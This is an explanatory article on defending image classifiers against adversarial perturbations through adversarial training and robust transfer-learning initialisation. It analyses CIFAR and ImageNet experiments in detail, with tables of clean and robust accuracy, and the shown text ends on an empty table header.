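# Robust initialisation and adversarial training: using transfer learning to strengthen adversarial defences

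## Attacks, adversarial training and transfer learning

Robust initialisation is a defence for image classifiers against adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked images. Robust initialisation starts this training from the weights of a network already adversarially trained on another task, in the hope that some of its resistance carries over. The method draws on research into attacks and defences, and into transfer learning, the reuse of a network on a task other than the one it first learned.

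### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. It computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier picks a different class, although a person would still see the same thing. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes this as evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model but doesn't interfere with its training.

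Most work on robust transfer defines a "small" change by limiting how much each pixel value can change. The attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than ε, the perturbation budget (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change). An attacker can therefore change all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by the full ε at once.

The usual budgets are 4/255 and 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels. Some authors write this budget as ε = 8, omitting the 255, while others scale pixels from 0 to 1 and write 0.031. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (Davchev, Korres and colleagues, 2019) scales them from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so its ε of 0.0625 is the same budget to within rounding. Attack code also clips the altered values to the valid range, as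 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, since no pixel can be brighter than 255.

### FGSM and PGD

Ordinary training computes how the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, would change with each weight, and then shifts the weights to lower it. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels and shift those to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in one step:

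x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Taking the sign removes the size of each pixel's gradient and keeps only its direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε.

Against a linear model, no attack within the same limit does better than FGSM. Suppose the score is w·x with w = (0.5, −1, 2), and an attacker who wants to raise it can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. FGSM follows the signs of the weights and adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) to the input. The score rises by 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.35, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5. Further steps add nothing, because the gradient is still w and every input has already moved as far as it can in the direction that raises the score.

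The same sum explains why changes too small to notice can do so much damage. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. For a 32 × 32 colour image with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. Random noise that moved each value up or down by 8/255 would typically shift the score by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this linear effect the main reason neural networks have adversarial examples.

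Networks are not linear, however, and where the loss curves, one long step can overshoot. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found markedly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Suppose that changing a single pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − 10δ², again with ε = 0.1. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM moves the full 0.1, where the gain has fallen back to zero. Steps of 0.025 would reach the peak gain of 0.025 at δ = 0.05 after two moves and stay there.

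Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack recomputes the gradient at the current image before each step. Despite the name projected gradient descent (PGD), it increases the loss; formally, it is descent on the negative loss. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained with seven attack steps of size 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, starting from a random point within the budget. Many later authors copied this recipe and called it PGD-7, after the number of steps.

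### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also gave the defence its usual mathematical form, a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change to an image that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data (the E). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the solution. One step of training then runs as follows.

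1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack: compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, take a signed step, project, and repeat until PGD has taken its seven steps.
4. Give the attacked images to the network with their correct labels, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.
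5. Throw the attacked images away. The next batch faces an attack on the new weights.

Adversarial training needs new attacks each time because the network changes as it trains. Images attacked in advance would soon be aimed at an outdated version of the network.

The fourth step simplifies the calculation by treating the attacked image as fixed, although slightly different weights would have led to a slightly different attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but they defend the simplification on the grounds that the loss on attacked images falls steadily in practice.

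FGSM can replace PGD in the third step. It requires only one gradient with respect to the pixels, but risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of nearly all robustness to PGD. Training methods also differ in how much clean data they keep. The min-max formula has no clean term, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and attacked data equally, as did Davchev and colleagues, who wanted accuracy on both.

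A more structured compromise comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's errors under attack into images it gets wrong anyway and images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them over. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

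Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for the clean image and f(x′) the list for the attacked one. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ more, so it penalises any change in the probabilities under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first; Zhang and colleagues, who write it as 1/λ, mostly used 1 or 6. Their attack searches for the x′ that maximises the second term. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of robust fine-tuning, keeps the formula but builds x′ by maximising the ordinary loss, so the name TRADES refers to slightly different procedures in different papers.

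### White-box, black-box and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and the figure means little unless both are specified.

A white-box attack uses the model's own gradients, as FGSM and PGD do in the formulas above. NIST defines the term more broadly, as an attack with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and explains that testing under this assumption shows how a model performs against the worst-case adversary. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, but can query the model many times to search for a change that works, or train a surrogate model, attack it using its gradients, and submit the resulting images to the target. The surrogate method often succeeds because different networks tend to fail on the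 same altered images. The literature calls this a transfer attack, but what transfers between models is the altered image, not the weights as in transfer learning.

A white-box attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness results to weak attacks. PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice weakens the attack. The usual cross-entropy loss can also weaken it, because the gradient can shrink to exactly zero when a network is extremely confident, leaving the attack no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

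Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between class scores, which does not fade as the model's confidence grows. The third attack, FAB, is also white-box and looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is black-box and uses up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model withstands all four attacks. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not a conclusive one, and it has become a standard test alongside plain PGD, which is less strict. A PGD figure from one paper therefore cannot be compared with an AutoAttack figure from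 another, even at the same perturbation budget.

### Transfer learning and its variants

A classifier f consists of a backbone g, which turns the image into a list of features, and a head h, usually a single linear layer, which turns the features into class scores, so f(x) = h(g(x)). In transfer learning, a developer trains a network on a source task, keeps the backbone, replaces the head, whose outputs correspond to the source's classes, and trains on the target task. To go from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, for example, the developer replaces the 100-output head with a 10-output one, usually with random weights. The target training has an ordinary pretrained start if the source training used only clean images, and a robust start if it was adversarial.

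The developer must then decide which weights to update. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while linear probing freezes the backbone and updates only the head. Davchev and colleagues also try an intermediate option, unfreezing the last block of layers.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains the head and a small set of other weights while the rest stay frozen. Developers use it mostly on transformers, which for images means networks that cut the picture into patches, represent each patch as a vector called a token, and let the tokens exchange information through attention layers. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, work with four such methods:

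- Adapters are small modules inserted into each layer. In the design of *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), a module squeezes the features into a few dimensions, applies a non-linear function, expands them again and adds the result to its own input.
- LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction to it, giving W₀ + BA. B and A are thin matrices, so the correction has few parameters: for a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, it has 12,288 numbers in place of 589,824. B starts at zero, which means that the backbone begins target training exactly as the source training left it.
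- Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds after multiplying by its weights. *Towards a Unified View on Visual Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2022) lists it under its other name, BitFit.
- Visual prompt tuning adds learnable tokens beside the image's own tokens at every layer. The backbone itself does not change.

Any of these choices can be combined with adversarial training on the target, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues write it as the min-max problem above, with the weights split into frozen and tunable groups. The outer minimisation changes only the tunable weights, but the attack in the inner maximisation is still computed against the whole network, including the frozen weights.

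### Source training crossed with target training

Training on the source and on the target can each be clean or adversarial, which gives four cases. The arrow notation follows Davchev and colleagues, where "nat" (natural) means clean training and "pgd" means training against PGD.

| | Clean training on the target | Adversarial training on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training on the source | nat→nat | nat→pgd |
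| Adversarial training on the source | pgd→nat | pgd→pgd |

With FGSM as the training attack, "fgsm" takes the place of "pgd" on either side of the arrow.

The nat→nat case is ordinary transfer learning with no defence. In pgd→nat the target training never includes an attack, so any robust accuracy beyond that of nat→nat must come from the source weights; this is inherited robustness. The gap between pgd→pgd and nat→pgd measures the value of a robust start when the target training is adversarial in both cases. Comparing pgd→pgd with nat→nat would also count the effect of adversarial training on the target. A fifth case, adversarial training on the target from random weights, is not in the table but is the natural baseline for whether transfer helped at all.

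### Why start from another task

The most obvious reason to use transfer learning in adversarial training is that it saves computation. An attack with K steps needs about K extra passes through the network for every batch, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, with K at 10, estimates that robust fine-tuning takes ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) timed a medium-sized case, training a Swin transformer for 40 passes over Caltech256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, on one A100 graphics processor. Full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours on clean images and 13.50 hours against PGD-7, while linear probing took 0.71 and 11.98 hours. Freezing the backbone therefore saves little time in adversarial training, because most of the time is spent making the attacked images rather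 than updating weights. Transfer saves computation because it needs fewer passes over the data than training from scratch. The computationally intensive source training need happen only once, and others have often done it already and made the robust weights available to download.

The other reason is that a robust classifier generally needs more training examples, because it has to be right throughout a small region around each image and not just at the image itself. Many target tasks have few examples, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* names medical imaging and aerospace as fields where practitioners regularly face this problem. Source datasets are usually far larger, and Zhao and Bagchi list partial relief from the shortage as one benefit of pretraining.

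## A controlled comparison of source and target training on CIFAR

Researchers can measure what a robust start contributes by training the same network on the same source and target tasks in all four combinations of clean and adversarial training, keeping everything else fixed. Davchev and colleagues did this in 2019 for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their headline result is a 5.2-point gain in accuracy under white-box PGD, but their full table, which covers 25 networks, is more informative.

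### The experiment

The source task is CIFAR-100 and the target task is CIFAR-10. Both datasets have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. The network is ResNet-56, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It has an initial convolutional layer, three blocks of 18 layers each, with 16, 32 and 64 filters per layer respectively, and a linear head.

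Davchev and colleagues trained three source networks on CIFAR-100: one on clean images, one against FGSM and one against PGD. They then moved each to CIFAR-10 in three ways, retraining only the last layer (the head), the last block, or all 56 layers. The last block has the widest layers, so it holds about three quarters of the network's 0.85 million weights, while the head has 650. When both stages were adversarial, they used the same attack. Four networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights served as baselines.

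Each adversarial batch had 100 clean images and attacked versions of the same 100 images. PGD took seven steps, each a quarter of the budget. The surrogate for the black-box tests was a DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images.

The rows for clean and PGD training are as follows, with all figures in per cent.

| Training | Layers retrained | Clean | Black-box FGSM | Black-box PGD | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD |
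|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nat, no transfer | – | 92.5 | 34.7 | 12.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| pgd, no transfer | – | 83.9 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 45.4 | 36.1 |
| nat→nat | last layer | 73.1 | 33.5 | 30.2 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| pgd→nat | last layer | 64.9 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| nat→pgd | last layer | 52.2 | 30.6 | 32.8 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| pgd→pgd | last layer | 61.3 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 25.6 | 20.3 |
| nat→nat | last block | 91.2 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
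| pgd→nat | last block | 84.6 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 26.2 | 12.5 |
| nat→pgd | last block | 60.8 | 31.6 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| pgd→pgd | last block | 81.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| nat→nat | all | 92.6 | 35.0 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| pgd→nat | all | 91.4 | 42.4 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| nat→pgd | all | 81.5 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 45.6 | 39.2 |
| pgd→pgd | all | 82.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 47.7 | 41.3 |

### Where the 5.2 points come from

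The headline comparison is between pgd→pgd with all layers retrained (41.3%) and PGD training from random weights (36.1%). Davchev and colleagues credit the 5.2-point difference to robust initialisation. But only the first network was pretrained, so the difference combines the benefit of pretraining with the benefit of making it adversarial. The nat→pgd network, which had ordinary pretraining, reached 39.2%. Ordinary pretraining therefore accounts for 3.1 points of the difference, and the robust start accounts for the other 2.1.

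That makes the robust start look like the junior partner, at least until one applies the same subtraction to the other columns.

| Change in accuracy, in points | Clean | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining (nat→pgd minus no transfer) | −2.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 |
| Robust start (pgd→pgd minus nat→pgd) | +1.1 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Both together | −1.3 | +2.3 | +5.2 |

Ordinary pretraining lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points alongside its 3.1-point gain, and barely helped against FGSM. It may only have moved the model along the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which a different weighting of the clean loss could also do. The robust start improved all three figures.

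A difference of 2.1 points is small enough that it might be due to chance. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this is 0.49 points for both 41.3% and 39.2%, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.49² + 0.49²), or about 0.7 points. The gain is about three standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 3.5 points. The true standard error of the difference is probably somewhat smaller, because this calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both networks were tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

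Sampling error covers only the choice of test images. Two runs of the same training also end with different weights, and Davchev and colleagues report a single figure for each network, with no spread across runs. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) gives a rough idea of how large that spread might be. It repeated one adversarial training recipe five times, using a ResNet-18 and a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. Accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If ResNet-56 varies as little, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, which is too small to explain the gain of 2.1 points.

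It may well vary more, though. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed and stopping each at 99.4% accuracy. They measured the share of images for which software could prove that no permitted change would alter the network's prediction. At one perturbation budget, this share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The figure doesn't carry over to ResNet-56, because the networks had no adversarial training and provable robustness on 100 images varies more than accuracy under PGD. It is still a good reason to want results from more than one seed.

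### How many layers the target training can change

Robust initialisation helps far more when the early layers stay frozen. Under PGD training on the target, it raises white-box PGD accuracy by 2.1 points when all layers are retrained, by 38.1 points when only the last block is retrained (from 1.0% to 39.1%), and by 20.3 points when only the last layer is retrained (from 0.0% to 20.3%). Seed variation as large as that in the ResNet-18 runs could not plausibly explain the two larger gains.

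Adversarial training does more harm than good when the earlier layers are frozen after clean source training. Retraining the last block against PGD lowers clean accuracy by 30.4 points compared with retraining it on clean images, and yields only 1.0% robust accuracy. A lack of trainable weights is unlikely to be the reason, since three quarters of the network could change.

The gain is smaller when training only the last layer than when training the last block because the frozen features give the new head too little information. Even without adversarial training, a new head on frozen CIFAR-100 features reaches just 73.1% clean accuracy. The robust version, pgd→pgd, reaches 61.3%, which is an upper limit on its accuracy under attack.

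When only the last block is retrained, combining adversarial source and target training also gives a much better result (39.1%) than adversarial source training alone (12.5%, pgd→nat) or adversarial target training alone (1.0%, nat→pgd). When all layers are retrained, adversarial target training accounts for nearly all of the gain. It gives 39.2% alone (nat→pgd), compared with 41.3% for both together (pgd→pgd) and 0.0% for adversarial source training alone (pgd→nat).

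For a developer who can download robust weights, the useful comparison is between pgd→pgd with the last block retrained and nat→pgd with everything retrained. Their accuracies under white-box PGD are 39.1% and 39.2%, and they are within 0.2 points of each other on clean images. Davchev and colleagues recommend the last-block option as a good compromise that takes much less training time, but they give no timings. Zhao and Bagchi's timings give reason to doubt that saving, since freezing the backbone saved little time in their experiments.

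### Clean retraining and FGSM

The pgd→nat rows show inherited robustness. When the early layers stay frozen, clean training on CIFAR-10 leaves 12.0% or 12.5% robust accuracy, about a third of the 36.1% from PGD training with random initial weights. When clean training updates every layer, clean accuracy rises to 91.4% but no white-box PGD robustness remains.

In the bachelor's thesis *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, Wünsch (2026) transferred robustness in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, and also between sets of handwritten characters. Overall, about 66% of the robustness remained after clean retraining. That is a larger share than a third, but the two figures aren't comparable, because Wünsch measured robustness by the smallest change that fools the network on a typical image, not by accuracy at a fixed budget.

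The FGSM rows look quite different from the PGD ones.

| Training | Layers retrained | Clean | Black-box PGD | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fgsm, no transfer | – | 87.1 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 13.5 |
| nat→fgsm | last layer | 69.3 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| fgsm→fgsm | last layer | 66.6 | 60.0 | 42.7 | 0.2 |
| nat→fgsm | last block | 77.3 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 0.5 |
| fgsm→fgsm | last block | 87.2 | 76.6 | 67.5 | 2.9 |
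| nat→fgsm | all | 88.1 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 1.8 |
| fgsm→fgsm | all | 85.7 | 66.3 | 72.3 | 1.5 |

When all layers are retrained, fgsm→fgsm scores 1.5% under white-box PGD, compared with 13.5% without transfer. Davchev and colleagues infer that adversarial training on both tasks has a negative effect when the attack takes only one step. But nat→fgsm scores only 1.8%, so starting from an FGSM-trained model can't be the main cause. The 13.5% may also be fragile, because a second FGSM baseline scored only 0.2% when trained without the team's correction for label leaking, in which FGSM images reveal their correct class. High accuracy under FGSM with almost none under PGD is typical of catastrophic overfitting, although final scores alone can't establish whether the loss of accuracy was sudden.

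The number of retrained layers has a similar effect on accuracy against FGSM itself. Starting from an FGSM-trained model raises this accuracy by 29.6 points when only the last layer is retrained and by 25.6 points when only the last block is, but lowers it by 6.1 points when all layers are retrained.

### Black-box attacks

Transfer doesn't improve on the baseline under black-box attack. The best pgd→pgd network scores 80.1% on FGSM images and 80.9% on PGD images, while PGD training without transfer scores 81.1% and 82.1%. These deficits of 1.0 and 1.2 points are close to the 1.3 points by which pgd→pgd trails on clean images, so the surrogate's attacks lower both networks' accuracy by about the same amount.

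There was also little room for improvement, because the DenseNet images lowered each network's accuracy by less than three points. Any difference between PGD-trained networks would therefore barely show in this test. An adversarially trained surrogate might have made the test harder.

A black-box score also reflects more than robustness. The undefended nat→nat network with a new last layer has 30.2% accuracy on black-box PGD images, compared with 12.6% for the undefended network trained directly on CIFAR-10, even though its clean accuracy is 19 points lower. The most likely reason is that its features come from CIFAR-100 and have less in common with those of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, so images made to fool the DenseNet fool it less often.

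PGD source training keeps more of its black-box protection than FGSM source training when the last block is retrained on clean images. Against black-box PGD, pgd→nat scores 81.6%, almost the same as the 82.1% without transfer, while fgsm→nat drops from 82.2% to 65.1%. Davchev and colleagues take this as evidence that PGD training produces more general features.

### Low-level and high-level features

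Davchev and colleagues explain these results by the features that different layers detect. Early layers tend to respond to simple features such as edges, and late layers to objects and their parts. The researchers argue that robust low-level features are enough to stop black-box attacks, but that white-box attacks can also target high-level features, so resisting them requires adversarial training of the later layers too.

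The last-block rows fit the first half of this account well. In pgd→nat, robust early layers with a clean-trained last block give almost full protection against black-box attacks. In nat→pgd, the reverse arrangement, accuracy is only about 31% under black-box attacks and 1.0% under white-box PGD. White-box attacks therefore exploit weak early layers too, and robust early layers are necessary against both kinds of attack.

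The second half of the account has weaker support. As it predicts, retraining the last block adversarially instead of cleanly, on robust early layers, raises white-box PGD accuracy from 12.5% to 39.1%. But when only the last layer is retrained, pgd→nat and pgd→pgd have the same frozen features at every level and still score 12.0% and 20.3%, so the 8.3-point difference comes from the 650 parameters in the head. Most of the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that white-box PGD is a stronger attack than adversarial images generated on a DenseNet, and partial robustness stops only weak attacks. Davchev and colleagues have no test that separates a stronger attack from one aimed at higher-level features.

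Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, later examined the role of depth more directly. They split cleanly and adversarially trained networks at successive depths, reset the layers on one side of the split, and retrained them with the other training method while freezing the rest. On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining only the late layers did not make a cleanly trained network robust. Retraining only the first two of six modules on clean images destroyed an adversarially trained network's robustness but had little effect on its clean accuracy. For ResNet-18, the benefit of adversarial training levelled off after about the first seven layers.

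This is good evidence that robust early layers are necessary. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that they are also sufficient, even under a white-box PGD attack of 200 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the 12.5% for pgd→nat. The results may differ because Siddiqui and Breuel retrained the late layers on the same task as the early layers, while Davchev and colleagues trained them on new classes. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset of bigger photographs, the middle layers mattered too, so which layers matter also depends on the data.

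Clean training can produce features that a robust classifier can use, despite the nat→pgd result. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took a cleanly trained ResNet-20 and adversarially trained only its batch normalisation layers. These layers standardise each feature using its average and spread over a batch of images, then scale and shift it by learned amounts. They held only 0.15% of the parameters but were spread throughout the network. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 0.2% to 29.5%, compared with 41.6% for full adversarial training. The same procedure on random features reached only 2.0%.

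So the original filters could support moderate robustness once training scaled down the more fragile ones, though clean accuracy fell by about 26 points. The 1.0% for nat→pgd therefore applies to early layers trained on clean images and then frozen, and a few trainable parameters in those layers might have changed it considerably.

### What one small network and two related datasets leave open

The absolute robust accuracies are probably too high, because seven steps is a short attack. When Croce and Hein tested published defences with AutoAttack, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one of 49 cases, and more than ten points lower in 13 of them.

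Training on half-clean batches may make this worse. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that batch normalisation works poorly on a mixture of clean and attacked images, because the two have different statistics. Their ResNet-152 reached 20.9% on ImageNet under a PGD attack of 2,000 steps when half the training images were clean, and 39.2% when none were. Networks trained on the mixture also kept losing accuracy as the number of attack steps increased, so short attacks overstated their robustness. ResNet-56 also uses batch normalisation. All the PGD-trained networks in the comparison share this handicap, so it casts more doubt on their absolute accuracies than on the differences between them. Even so, a gap of 2.1 points might disappear with a better training method or a stricter test.

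The two datasets are also about as similar as a source and target can be without sharing images. Barz and Denzler note in *Do we train on test data?* that they share no classes or images, but that both come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures from web searches, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Some classes are closely related, such as buses and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and cars and large trucks in CIFAR-10. Early layers trained on one dataset should therefore suit the other unusually well, and the strong results for frozen early layers depend on this. Transfer from everyday photographs to medical scans would be much harder.

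The source dataset is also no larger than the target, and the target has plenty of images, so the comparison doesn't measure how much more robust initialisation would help when target images are scarce.

Network size could affect the result in either direction. Xie and Yuille found that adversarial training kept benefiting from extra depth up to 638 layers, well past the point where clean accuracy had stopped improving much. ResNet-56 has 0.85 million weights and may be too small to benefit fully from robust source training. However, because its capacity is so limited, a better initialisation may help it more than it would help a large network.

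Finally, Davchev and colleagues varied how many layers the target training could change but not how long it lasted, and they don't report the number of epochs (passes over the training data). The ordinary start's 2.1-point disadvantage with all layers free was therefore measured at a single, unstated length of training, and shorter training could leave a larger one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* later varied both, comparing full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5, and linear probing for 50 across many pretrained backbones.

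## Adversarial pretraining and the features it passes on

Copied weights help a defence only if the features they compute are useful for the new classes and change little when an attacker alters the image. Suppose a new head gives the correct class the weights wᵢ and a rival class the weights vᵢ, one pair for each feature. If permitted attacks can change each feature by at most c, they can reduce the correct class's lead by at most c · Σ|wᵢ − vᵢ|. For example, if c = 0.1 and the absolute weight differences add up to 20, an image is safe from these attacks when its correct class leads every rival by more than 2.

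Clean source training puts no limit on c. Adversarial source training limits it only indirectly, by penalising attacks that change the source head's prediction. A feature can still move a long way if the source head gives it little weight or if another feature cancels it out, and a new head may weight those features differently. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much robustness carries over, though a source with more images and classes should carry over more.

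### ImageNet as the source

The CIFAR-100 source in Davchev and colleagues' comparison had no more images than the target. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) pretrained on a far larger source, ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Their network, Wide ResNet 28-10, has 28 layers and ten times as many filters per layer as the basic design. They were responding to evidence from Kaiming He and colleagues that pretraining only speeds up training, and that networks trained from random weights eventually catch up.

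The baseline was trained on CIFAR from random weights for 100 epochs, against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The other network was trained adversarially on the shrunken ImageNet, then fine-tuned adversarially on CIFAR for only five epochs. The fine-tuning updated every weight, but at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the baseline's starting rate. The test attack was 20-step PGD. All figures are in per cent.

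| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, from random weights | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy barely changed. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed fairly close to its original value under stronger attacks. It was 57.2% against a 100-step attack, and 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images when the attack could also restart from 1,000 random points. Croce and Hein later measured 54.9% with AutoAttack.

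The pretraining attack had to be untargeted, which means it raised the loss in any way it could. Earlier work on ImageNet had often used targeted attacks, which push each image towards one chosen wrong class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that neither pretraining with targeted attacks nor clean pretraining gave substantial robustness, though they give no figures. Clean pretraining did better in the CIFAR comparison, where nat→pgd with all layers retrained came within 2.1 points of pgd→pgd. The difference is probably due to the short target training. Five epochs at a low learning rate leave the weights close to their initial values, so those values have to be robust already.

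ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so pretraining might simply have covered CIFAR-10's classes already. To check, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the experiment with a smaller network. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points, and some of that drop may come from pretraining on fewer images.

They also froze the backbone and adversarially trained only the last layer, which gave 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, this layer has 6,410 parameters, and the backbone had never been trained on CIFAR images. With CIFAR-100 as the source, the equivalent CIFAR-10 figure was 20.3%. The larger source probably explains much of the improvement, but the network was also far larger, and no experiment here separates the two effects.

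### Robust overfitting and a fairer baseline

The baseline in this comparison was weaker than it needed to be. It correctly classified 100% of its attacked training images but only 45.8% of attacked test images. The pretrained network may have done better partly because five gentle epochs gave it too little time to memorise its training set.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured how much harm this memorising does. A network trained on clean images can usually keep training after it fits all of them without losing test accuracy. In adversarial training, however, they found that robust test accuracy peaks and then falls while the training loss keeps improving, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, the accuracy of a Wide ResNet 28-10 fell from 56.8% shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 to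 48.6% by epoch 200. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

Robust overfitting shows only on new images, because the network still resists the training attack on its training images. Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, can be detected with PGD even on training images.

Early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch, avoids most of the loss and doesn't require using the test set. With a smaller ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues chose the epoch using 1,000 held-out training images and got 53.1%, against 53.3% for the best epoch on the test set.

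This considerably changes the result for adversarial pretraining. Rice and colleagues also tested their early-stopped network under a 20-step attack and got 57.7%, slightly above the pretrained network's 57.4%. The two attacks differ in detail, so AutoAttack gives a better comparison. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) supplies two of the rows below, using the best checkpoint for each method. Its method, weight perturbation, shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss before each update, so that training finds weights whose loss is less sensitive to small shifts.

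| CIFAR-10 comparison | Attack | Random start (%) | Adversarial pretraining (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
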